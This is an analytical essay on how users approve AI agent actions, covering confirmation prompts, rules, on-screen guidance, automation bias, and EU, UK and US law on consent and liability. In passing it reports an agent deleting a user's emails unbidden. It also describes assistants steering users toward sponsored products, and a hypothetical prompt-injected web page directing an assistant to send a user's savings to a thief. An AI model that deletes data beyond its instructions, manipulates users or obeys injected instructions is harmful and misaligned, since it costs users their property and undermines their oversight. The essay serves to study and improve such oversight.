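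Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula measures losses only in time. In their experiment, the agent could redo any step it got wrong. The formula doesn't fit deleting the template, because redoing that step won't bring the file back. The user also has to check such a step before the agent takes it, whereas users in the experiment checked steps the agent had already taken. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the formula, and considering mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

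A rough calculation shows how much time a mandatory check could save. Suppose the check takes 10 seconds, one deletion in a hundred is wrong, and rebuilding a lost file takes two hours, or 7,200 seconds. If the user catches half of the wrong deletions, each prompt saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 7,200 = 36 seconds, well over the time spent checking. At the 13.6 per cent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the saving falls to just under 10 seconds, slightly less than the check takes. If the colleague has to rebuild the template, a formula that counts only the user's time puts the saving at zero.

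### How much one approval should cover

A standing rule is the broadest form of approval, since it can settle a whole kind of action indefinitely. Yan's experiment, with its preregistered methods and main hypotheses, is the best test of whether users can write such rules. As described earlier, people who set rules stopped fewer of the overreaching actions than people who answered every prompt. Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-setting group, but they don't explain this gap. Without them it was 25 percentage points, although only 16 rule-setters remained.

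Both actions involving private information, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, went beyond the task, so users would have lost nothing by setting a "never" rule. Only 10 of the 35 people who set rules did so, while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". When the agent then asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed. Including the two who had allowed it in advance, 19 of the 35 (54 per cent) let the agent read the messages, compared with 12 of 34 (35 per cent) in the group that set no rules and answered every prompt.

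Yan can't explain why rule-setters were more permissive when the agent asked. They may have felt already protected by their rules. Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the time spent writing them offset much of the gain, at least over a single simulated day. Yan suggests building narrower rules from experience. For example, after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else.

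Approving a plan covers more than approving a single step but less than setting a rule. Users do seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of them. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues wanted a plan to highlight its risky steps. They also wanted to know when the agent departed from the plan, because approval of the old plan doesn't cover the new one.

Approval of a single step has the narrowest scope, but the user may still need to know what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests four kinds of prompt for such approvals. Each of 80 volunteers used one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's stated rules. The two fullest prompts contained the same facts. One listed them chronologically, while the other put the user's original restriction at the top and combined the relevant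 facts into a statement of what the action would do, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
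| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more facts reduced harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and organising those facts reduced them by another 8.3. The benefit of organising is uncertain, since after statistical adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Organising also made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether or not the facts were organised.

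Even with the best prompt, people let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests, in a test where half of all requests were harmful and they had good reason to be suspicious. They also took about twice as long to answer it as a short description. Answering forty such prompts would take 22 minutes, so they make sense only for the few actions with serious consequences.

Besides the risk of harm, an assistant has reason to ask when a request leaves open a choice that the user would want to make. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with a study in which four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week. In one case, the agent was asked to buy the cheapest sparkling water and picked one of several flavours at the same price without mentioning the others. A sighted user might have noticed them on the screen. In later interviews about a selection of such tasks, participants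 had been unaware in 95 per cent of cases that there was more than one valid option.

The agent they then built, also called Morae, tries to pause at such choices. At each step it generates questions about the request, such as whether several options fit, and answers them from what is on the screen. If the choice is unclear and the agent has gathered enough detail for the user to decide, it stops and presents the options in a form a screen reader can read aloud.

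Ten other blind or low-vision people tried Morae, OpenAI's Operator and a simpler agent on shopping, calendar and document tasks. With Morae they completed an average of 5.5 tasks, compared with 3.9 with Operator, and made about four choices that matched their preferences, compared with three. Tasks took longer with Morae (129 seconds, compared with 87), largely because people made decisions that the other agents had made for them.

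Morae had difficulty recognising real choices. In a separate test on 256 tasks, about 40 per cent of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early, and it missed about 30 per cent of the points where it should have paused. Newer models may do better, but a missed pause is hard for the user to detect because there is no sign that there was a choice.

### Handing over the final click

An agent could do the reversible steps itself, then stop and use on-screen guidance only for the most consequential click, marking the button for the user to press. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues described almost the same arrangement, in which the agent would log in, add the payment method and do everything else, but stop before the final step.

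In the shared folder, the agent could find the old files, select them and scroll to the top of the list. If the system records when people open files, the agent could also draw a box around the template and note that somebody opened it in January. It would then point to Delete and wait for the user.

The user would see one mark instead of forty, which would take much less time than full guidance and give them less chance to become habituated. With a mark, unlike a confirmation prompt, the user would be looking at the files themselves, and no new box would take the keyboard focus. The arrangement could also prevent a repeat of Yue's accident, as long as the software denies the agent the ability to delete, because an agent that lost its instructions could then do no worse than suggest the wrong emails.

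None of the studies discussed here tested whether users catch more mistakes this way. Interview participants only said what they wanted. Morae's users made their choices in the agent's own panel, and the agent then carried them out. A fair test would give people the same tasks with either a confirmation prompt or a handover, make nearly all final steps harmless, and count how many people stop at a rare harmful one. If the agent has been right fifty times in a row, users may well press the marked button as automatically as they press Allow.

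The user would also arrive late, with only one chance to notice the template instead of the several they would have had while sorting the files by hand. In the invoice example, the email window would show the right auditor and an attachment called report.csv, and pressing Send would complete the forbidden sequence just as pressing Allow would. A handover would therefore need the same statement of consequences as a good prompt, placed beside the button.

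Some consequential actions have no final button that the agent can leave for the user to press. A shell command can delete files without one, and in many programs a sharing setting takes effect as soon as someone picks it from the menu. To leave that choice to the user, the agent would have to stop with the menu still open, which it can do only if it, or the software controlling it, detects that the next click will take effect immediately.

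## When the guidance itself is wrong or dishonest

An agent that leaves the final click to the user still supplies the explanation for it. It might mark Delete in the shared folder and add, "Nobody has used these files since 2023." The user reads the list, sees the budget template, believes the explanation and presses the button. But a colleague opened the template in January, so the user's judgement rested on a false statement. Under the fourth premise of the argument for guidance, the click still counts as consent because the user made it after judging.

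Guidance can go wrong in three ways. The assistant may mark the wrong control, such as Delete when its instruction was to move the files. It may mark the right control for a goal the user doesn't have, such as Delete for someone who only wanted the old files out of sight. Or something on the screen may mislead it, such as an outdated note in the folder that reads "Everything here is backed up elsewhere."

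### Marks on the wrong control

Researchers test whether an AI model can find a control by giving it a screenshot and a short instruction, then checking whether the point it picks falls inside the right control. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes two common tests. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,269 tasks on ordinary phone, desktop and web screens, and ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,555 tasks on larger, more crowded screens with smaller targets.

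Models found the right control much less often on crowded screens. The model in *GroundAnything* (2026) found it 95.60 per cent of the time on ordinary screens and 75.96 per cent on crowded ones. For the model in *Seg2Click* (2026), the figures were 94.10 and 55.22 per cent. The best crowded-screen result that *MHVF* (2026) compiled was 87.9 per cent, from a system that uses GPT-5.5 and crops the screenshot in stages to zoom in on the target.

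Small error rates add up over a long task. If each mark is right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance that ten marks in a row are right is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy of each mark | What the accuracy represents | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95.6% | The higher of the two ordinary-screen scores | 64% |
| 87.9% | The best crowded-screen score | 28% |
| 76.0% | The same model as in the first row, on crowded screens | 6% |
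| 99.5% | The accuracy needed for a 95% chance | 95% |

The table probably makes current assistants look worse than they are. If each OSWorld-Verified task took ten clicks, Claude Fable 5 would have needed about 98.5 per cent of its clicks to be right to score 86.0 per cent, unless it corrected some mistakes. A pointing assistant can also correct mistakes if it looks at the screen again before each step, as an agent does, but not if it plans all ten marks from the first screenshot.

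The user may also notice a misplaced mark, because it often contradicts the instruction. If the assistant says "click Save" and points to Print, anyone who can read both words can see the mistake. Icons without labels are harder to check. In computer-aided design programs, the *GroundAnything* model found the right icon 71.88 per cent of the time, and users who need a guide may not know the icons well enough to notice the errors.

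An assistant also has to decide what needs explaining. In *GuideWeb*, Gan, Tsujii and colleagues (2026) collected 996 website home pages and had an AI model and human reviewers choose up to five items per page that deserved a guide. GPT-5 proposed 2,328 guides for the test pages, but only 356 matched the reviewers' choices. A smaller model trained for the task did better, but scored 30.79 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its choices that were right with the share of the reviewers' choices it found.

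These scores reflect unnecessary guidance, such as a guide to a self-explanatory button, as well as wrong guidance, so they are not error rates for individual steps. The study also tested models from 2025. Still, a page covered in needless marks would encourage habituation.

### The wrong goal and the misleading page

When the assistant has misunderstood the goal, checking its on-screen mark against its written instruction won't reveal the mistake, because the two agree. For example, an assistant that misinterprets "clear out the old files" may write "click Delete" and draw an arrow pointing to Delete.

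Gan and colleagues have their models write a goal for each guide as a question, such as "How do I log in to my account?" They suggest that software could use this question to check whether the user has the same goal. For the shared folder, the assistant could ask, "Do you want to remove these files permanently for everyone?" That would expose the misunderstanding before the first mark appears, though Gan and colleagues did not test whether users notice when a stated goal is wrong.

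Sometimes an assistant's guidance serves its maker's goals, as when a shopping assistant points to a product because the seller has paid for the placement. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed an AI system steering them towards sponsored products. Labelling the products "Sponsored" did not significantly weaken the effect.

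An assistant that only shows the user where to click reads the same screen as an agent that clicks for them, so manipulative web pages and prompt injections could mislead it too. It can't do harm unless the user clicks, but how much that protects users depends on how often they reject bad advice.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, acting on a system's incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. A user makes the first kind of error by pressing Delete because the assistant's arrow wrongly points to it. The user may make the second, less obvious kind by assuming that an already ticked box is fine because the assistant never mentioned it.

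In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary of their review in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), how people allocate their attention can explain both their reliance on automated advice and their failure to verify it. Advice makes checking seem less necessary, so people turn their attention elsewhere.

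This effect can be strong with AI. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot set up to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation. Those who could consult it did so on about half the puzzles. When its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time.

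That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. So access to wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, even though people often didn't ask for it. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent.

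Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) quotes Nave's explanation that people can adopt the AI's decision as their own without realising it. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because someone who mistakes the assistant's choice for their own has not knowingly authorised it to choose.

Expertise gives only some protection against wrong guidance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and people recruited online on decisions about teaching. When the AI showed them a wrong label, the tutors also answered wrongly 66.0 per cent of the time and the online recruits 75.5 per cent. Some of these answers would have been wrong without the AI, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer of these errors.

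The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Rejecting an on-screen arrow also takes extra work, because the user then has to work out the next step alone, which is what they wanted help with.

None of these experiments had people follow on-screen marks to use a computer program, and a wrong click may be easier to recognise than a wrong answer to a puzzle. But in all of them the person made the final decision, as with on-screen guidance, and many people still accepted incorrect advice.

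### Pressing the buttons for a scammer

Tech support scams provide evidence from outside the laboratory. The scammer typically persuades the victim that their computer or bank account is in danger, then talks them through a supposed repair. The victim may make a payment or give the scammer access to the machine.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, ranks tech and customer support fraud third among crime types by losses, at $2.1 billion in 2025. Victims lost another $3 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a supplier or manager and get an employee to send them money.

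Some of the tech support losses involve scammers who took control of the victim's computer, so the $2.1 billion doesn't measure how much people lost through their own clicks. It also doesn't measure how often the scams fail, because people who hang up rarely file a complaint. Scammers rely on fear and urgency, which an ordinary assistant has no reason to use. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often honest mistakes in guidance cause harm.

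But they show that having to press the buttons is weak protection against someone who controls the explanation. A victim who transfers money to a "safe account" may read every screen and intend every click, but did not consent to giving the money to a thief, whoever is legally liable for the payment. A dishonest assistant could exploit the same weakness, and users might be less suspicious of it than of a stranger on the phone because they installed it themselves.

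### The freedom to stop

Supporters of guidance can reply that a guided user can stop at any step, while an agent may finish before anyone can react. This is true and sometimes matters a great deal. When OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's emails, she had to run to her computer to stop it. If it had only shown her where to click, she could have stopped the deletions by not clicking.

Being able to stop helps most when the user can see a mistake before it does damage. A user who sees the assistant select this year's files by mistake can stop before any are deleted. This ability is much less useful when each step looks harmless, since sorting by date, selecting a block of files and pressing Delete are all normal parts of tidying a folder.

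More steps don't necessarily protect the user better. If a user had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing the problem at each of ten steps, the chance of noticing it at least once would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. But if the only clue is the template's name, which is visible at a single step, the chance is still 10 per cent. The other nine steps only add time and perhaps make the assistant seem more competent.

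People also seem less willing to decline a question once they have seen an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six difficult questions about details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

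In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The last experiment is closer to on-screen guidance because the advice appeared automatically. In that experiment, people declined 35 per cent of the questions without AI and 1 per cent with it. When a right answer earned them ten cents and a wrong one lost them ten cents, those figures rose to 39 and 7 per cent.

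These experiments used film trivia and small losses of ten cents. People might hold back more when their own data is at risk, such as when deleting files. Even so, everyone in the experiments was free to decline, and the presence of an answer made them far less likely to do so.

Fraud victims can also keep paying for a long time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes an FBI programme that contacts people while they are being defrauded through cryptocurrency investments. Since 2024 it has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million. These people could have stopped paying at any time, but many apparently needed someone outside the scam to explain why they should.

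### Making users think before they follow

An assistant could describe what a step will do before showing where to click. The closest evidence for this comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between sending medical help and sending police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups sent police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, participants' decisions stayed unbiased.

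For the shared folder, this suggests that the assistant should write "This removes 38 files for everyone who uses the folder" before "Press Delete", because the instruction alone gives the user nothing to judge. But a wrong or dishonest assistant may also give a false description, so the number and names of the files should come from the file manager.

A separate system could also check the advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that made manipulative recommendations, such as an overpriced hotel with a lower rating. People followed 71.7 per cent of the recommendations without protection, and 53.7 per cent when a second AI system warned them at the time. Another group, who also had to write a response to the warning, followed 63.0 per cent, which was not clearly different from either of the other results. The warning alone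 therefore helped, but each group had only 30 people.

Marking the alternatives may also help. In the same experiment, people followed only 29.3 per cent of recommendations that unfairly favoured a brand, compared with 60 to 77 per cent for the other kinds of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest this may be because the brand choices named both options. The comparison was exploratory, and the choices differed in other ways. But an assistant could easily outline Move and Cancel as well as Delete, with a few words about what each does. The advice would also take less effort to reject, since the user would no longer have to find another route alone.

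The best-known remedy is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed the decisions of 199 people who were asked to make pictured meals healthier by identifying the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choosing a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

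| When the AI was wrong | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. Their effect was weaker for the full decision, including the replacement. People followed the AI's wrong advice 26 per cent of the time with a forcing function and 30 per cent without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the questions, people did better with the AI than without it, so removing it would have been a poor solution.

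Later results are less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, some did both, and the rest only clicked Proceed.

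People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who considered changes to a step, but neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked Proceed. In one statistical model, people who looked for assumptions gave less accurate verdicts than those who clicked Proceed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

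The timing of the question may explain part of the difference. Ghosh and colleagues' participants had already read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the United States Military Academy made their own identification before seeing the AI's. The rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was only 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets. However, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so deciding first can also make people stubborn. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between deciding first and their other two methods.

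Motivation and feedback may matter more than any particular question. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether each answer was correct rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while everyone else rejected 20.0 per cent. Computer users rarely get feedback that quickly, and someone who deletes the template may not hear about it until January.

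Asking people to choose first also needs adapting for on-screen guidance, because someone who doesn't know which button to press can't usefully guess. The assistant should ask about what the user does know. Before marking anything for deletion, it could show the list of files and ask, "Does anyone still use any of these files?" The user, unlike the assistant, might know whether the colleague still uses them, and can say so before an arrow makes the deletion seem settled. The assistant should ask only before consequential actions, and the question helps only with honest mistakes, since the maker of a dishonest assistant could leave it out.

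## What the law asks of an approval, and who answers for the click

A dishonest maker can leave out the question that would expose its assistant's bad advice, unless the law requires the assistant to ask it. Several laws already set conditions for a valid approval, though legislators wrote most of them for people who operate the computer themselves. The EU's AI Act has the most direct rule on how people should supervise AI, but as of December 2026 that rule does not yet apply to anyone.

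### What an overseer must be able to do

The rule is Article 14, which covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the official text, lists what the makers of these systems must enable human overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
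- stay aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a system to ask before it acts. An agent that works without prompts could comply if its overseer can follow the work and stop it in time. The stop button must halt the system "in a safe state", which is harder than just stopping it. If a user presses Esc while an agent is moving a shared folder file by file, colleagues may find some files in the old location and the rest in the new one.

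The wording on automation bias applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. An assistant that points to a button fits that description well, so the legislators evidently thought the danger remains even when a person makes the decision. But the duty is weak, because someone can be aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong arrow. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article on this clause, argues that the Act's focus on makers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

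The Act regulates the approval itself only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, though there are exceptions for police and border work.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their makers later change the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk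 systems, on quality management, was out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

### When a desktop assistant would be covered

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that they come under the ordinary rules for AI systems, and the high-risk duties apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act faces significant obstacles in dealing with agents because legislators wrote it before agents were in wide use.

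Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. An assistant sold for filtering job applications is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, while one sold for tidying folders is not, even if it deletes something important. The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, so an assistant that only shows a recruiter where to find the Reject button would probably be exempt, but probably not if it also suggests whom to reject.

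General assistants that can operate any program, including recruitment software, are the difficult case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat many of them as high-risk. If a maker presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the listed uses, the Commission would consider those uses part of its purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling them out in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. On that reading, a company that advertises its agent as able to do anything a person can do on a computer may have to comply with Article 14. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

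A high-risk assistant would still be high-risk if it left the click to the user. Under the draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect high-risk status because it does not change what the system is for.

Parts of the Act already apply to assistants that are not high-risk. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover a pointing assistant that tricks people into emptying their savings accounts, but probably not one that nudges them towards a slightly overpriced hotel.

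### Buying one drive and getting two

Older laws cover individual clicks in more detail. Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy one backup drive for €89 from an online shop in the EU. The quantity field is set to two, so the total is €178. The checkout page also has an unticked box that would let the shop share the customer's details with advertisers, and the assistant's steps include ticking it.

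With on-screen guidance, the user ticks the box and presses the order button where the assistant points. With a confirmation prompt, the user allows the agent to "complete the checkout". With direct action, the agent does everything after the user's first request.

**Sharing the data.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The shop can use the address for delivery without consent, because it can't fulfil the order without an address, but it needs consent to share data with the advertisers.

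The guided user's tick is probably valid if the shop explained the sharing clearly beside the box, even if the user didn't read the explanation. Permission for an agent to "complete the checkout" is not specific enough because it doesn't mention advertisers, though approval of a prompt that named them and the data they would receive might be. Under direct action, the user has expressed no wish about the data.

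In a 2020 case about the phone company Orange Romania, the EU's Court of Justice held that a signed contract did not prove consent when the company's staff had ticked the consent box before the customer signed. An AI agent works for the customer, not the company, so the case does not settle whether an agent's tick counts as the customer's consent. But a shop has to prove consent, and a tick from a person and a tick from an agent may look identical in its records.

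Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, an online shop must show the main features of the goods and the total price directly before the customer orders. The customer must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, and any order button must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the shop breaks this rule, the customer isn't bound by the order. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes the cost obvious.

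The guided user pressed a correctly labelled button and is bound. The other two users never saw the label. Courts could treat the agent as the customer's tool and count its click as the customer's acknowledgement, or they could hold that an acknowledgement has to come from a person. I think the first reading is more likely, because the shop has done all that the directive requires and cannot know what appeared on somebody else's confirmation card. But under that reading, a rule meant to ensure that a person sees the obligation to pay may be satisfied when only a program has seen it.

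An EU customer can usually withdraw from an online purchase of ordinary goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, no matter who clicked. For the extra drive, this right is more useful than an argument about the button. It doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for fixed dates.

EU payment law comes closest to requiring a well-designed confirmation prompt. For most online payments, the bank must check the customer's identity using at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). It must also make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The resulting code is specific to that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it.

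This check applies in all three arrangements, so even an agent that acts directly normally has to stop while the user's phone displays "€178" and the shop's name. The bank sends this message, so a mistaken or dishonest assistant can't alter it. A user who expected to pay €89 has a good chance of noticing. But if the agent had ordered a single drive of the wrong type for €89, the message would show the amount and shop the user expected.

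Banks can skip the check for some payments, including many under €30 and those to payees the customer has marked as trusted. A user who gives the agent the means to pass the check also loses the protection it offers. In a dispute, the bank can't rely on its records alone, because under the law a recorded use of a card or app does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

If the shop were American, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, would probably apply. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that a person uses to act or respond independently, in whole or in part, without a human reviewing each step. Two such agents can form a contract even if no human was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. An assistant's direct action therefore doesn't prevent a contract from forming.

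The Act also lets an individual undo some errors made in dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a shop's automated checkout. This applies only if the checkout gave the individual no chance to prevent or correct the error. After discovering the error, the individual must promptly tell the shop and follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and must not have benefited from them.

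The user who followed on-screen guidance made the error in dealing with the shop's system and could use this rule, unless the shop showed a review page with the quantity on it, as most shops do. The user who pressed Allow made the error in dealing with their own agent, and the rule's wording doesn't clearly cover that. When the program acted directly, it made the error rather than the user, so the user would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake.

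| Rule | Guided click | Confirmation prompt | Direct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to share data (EU) | Probably valid if the shop's explanation was clear | Valid only if the prompt described the sharing, and perhaps not then | Doubtful |
| Order button (EU) | The user pressed it and is bound | The agent pressed it; the user is probably bound | The agent pressed it; the user is probably bound |
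| Payment check (EU) | The bank shows the amount and payee | The same | The same |
| Correcting an error (US) | Possible if the shop gave no chance to correct it | Unclear | Probably only under the general law of mistake |

The guided user's approval is the easiest to recognise in law. This helps the shop as much as the user, because the approval is good evidence that the user agreed to share their data and pay for two drives, even though they wanted to do neither.

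### A deceived customer's own instruction

A person's own instruction can bind them even when a criminal has lied to them about its purpose. In March 2018, fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that their savings were at risk and that they were helping the authorities with an investigation. She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her before each payment, and the money disappeared after she confirmed both times that she had requested the payment and wanted to proceed.

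In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse or delay the payments Mrs Philipp had been deceived into making. A bank must normally carry out its customer's instructions promptly, and hers were clear. The deception didn't make them any less her instructions. The court left open only a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to get the money back.

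She did not consent by the moral standard used so far, because she was deceived about where the money was going, but in law she still authorised the payments. The phone calls were confirmation prompts, and they protected the bank's position but not her.

The judgment also means that a bank's duty to check when it suspects fraud doesn't protect customers who give the payment instruction themselves, as users following on-screen guidance do. In earlier cases, banks had sometimes been liable for paying out when they had reason to suspect fraud, but the instruction in those cases came from someone acting for the customer, such as a director stealing from the company. The Supreme Court explained that a director has no authority to defraud the company, so a suspicious bank has to check.

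Suppose a malicious web page contains an instruction for the assistant to send the user's savings to a thief. If the assistant only shows the user where to click, and the deceived user makes the payment, the user is in Mrs Philipp's position. If an agent makes the payment without asking, the user can argue that they never authorised it and that the bank owes them a refund. The bank could reply that the user gave the agent access, so the agent's instructions count as the user's. I don't know which side would win, but a user who made the final click would lose their stronger argument, that they never authorised the payment.

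Parliament and the regulator changed who bears such losses, but not who counts as having authorised the payment. Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. They can deduct an excess of up to £100, and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

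The scheme would not have covered the Philipps, because it applies only to payments within the UK. It also does not cover card purchases or honest mistakes, such as ordering two drives. It was written for people deceived by a fraudster, and it is uncertain how it would apply if the fraudster deceived only a program.

### Who gets the blame

Mrs Philipp at least chose to make the payments. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, describes people who are blamed for events they barely controlled. She compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

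One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts largely blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. An assistant that writes "backup complete" because it has clicked the Backup button would mislead its user in much the same way. If the user then deleted the originals, the computer's records would show a person deleting their own files.

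Confirmation prompts can create a moral crumple zone when the maker knows that few people read them. If testers miss most of the dangerous commands, as they did in Anthropic's study, a maker can't reasonably treat each approval as proof that the user accepted the risk, even though the record shows that the user pressed Allow.

On-screen guidance could shift even more of the blame onto the user, because it can leave less evidence. When an agent deletes a file, its log may show what it did and why. When a user clicks where an overlay points, the program receives an ordinary click and may record only that the user deleted the file. Unless the assistant records what it marked and said, a colleague who finds the template missing in January has no reason to suspect anyone but the user. Makers could largely fix this by saving each mark and instruction where the user can find it.

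The opposing view is that a clear human act makes accountability possible. The colleague needs to be able to ask somebody what happened to the template, and "the agent decided" is a poor answer if nobody at the company chose the step. Shops and banks also have to rely on what they can observe, and few shops would trust an order if customers could get out of it by proving they hadn't been paying attention. People may also take more care when they know an action will be attributed to them.

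Blaming the user is sometimes fair. A guided user who knew about the template, had its name on the screen and pressed Delete without looking could easily have prevented the loss. Under the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, this user had both the power to act differently and access to the facts. The user is therefore not merely a crumple zone, though they may share responsibility with the assistant's maker.

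I think both arguments are right, because a click helps establish who acted and when but is a poor basis for deciding who should bear the loss. The UK reimbursement scheme treats these questions separately, since the customer's instruction remains valid and the banks still pay.

Courts can also hold a company responsible for its chatbot's bad advice. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought the tickets himself, but the tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded him damages. That chatbot belonged to the seller, though, and an assistant's maker may be harder to hold liable when the user buys from another company.

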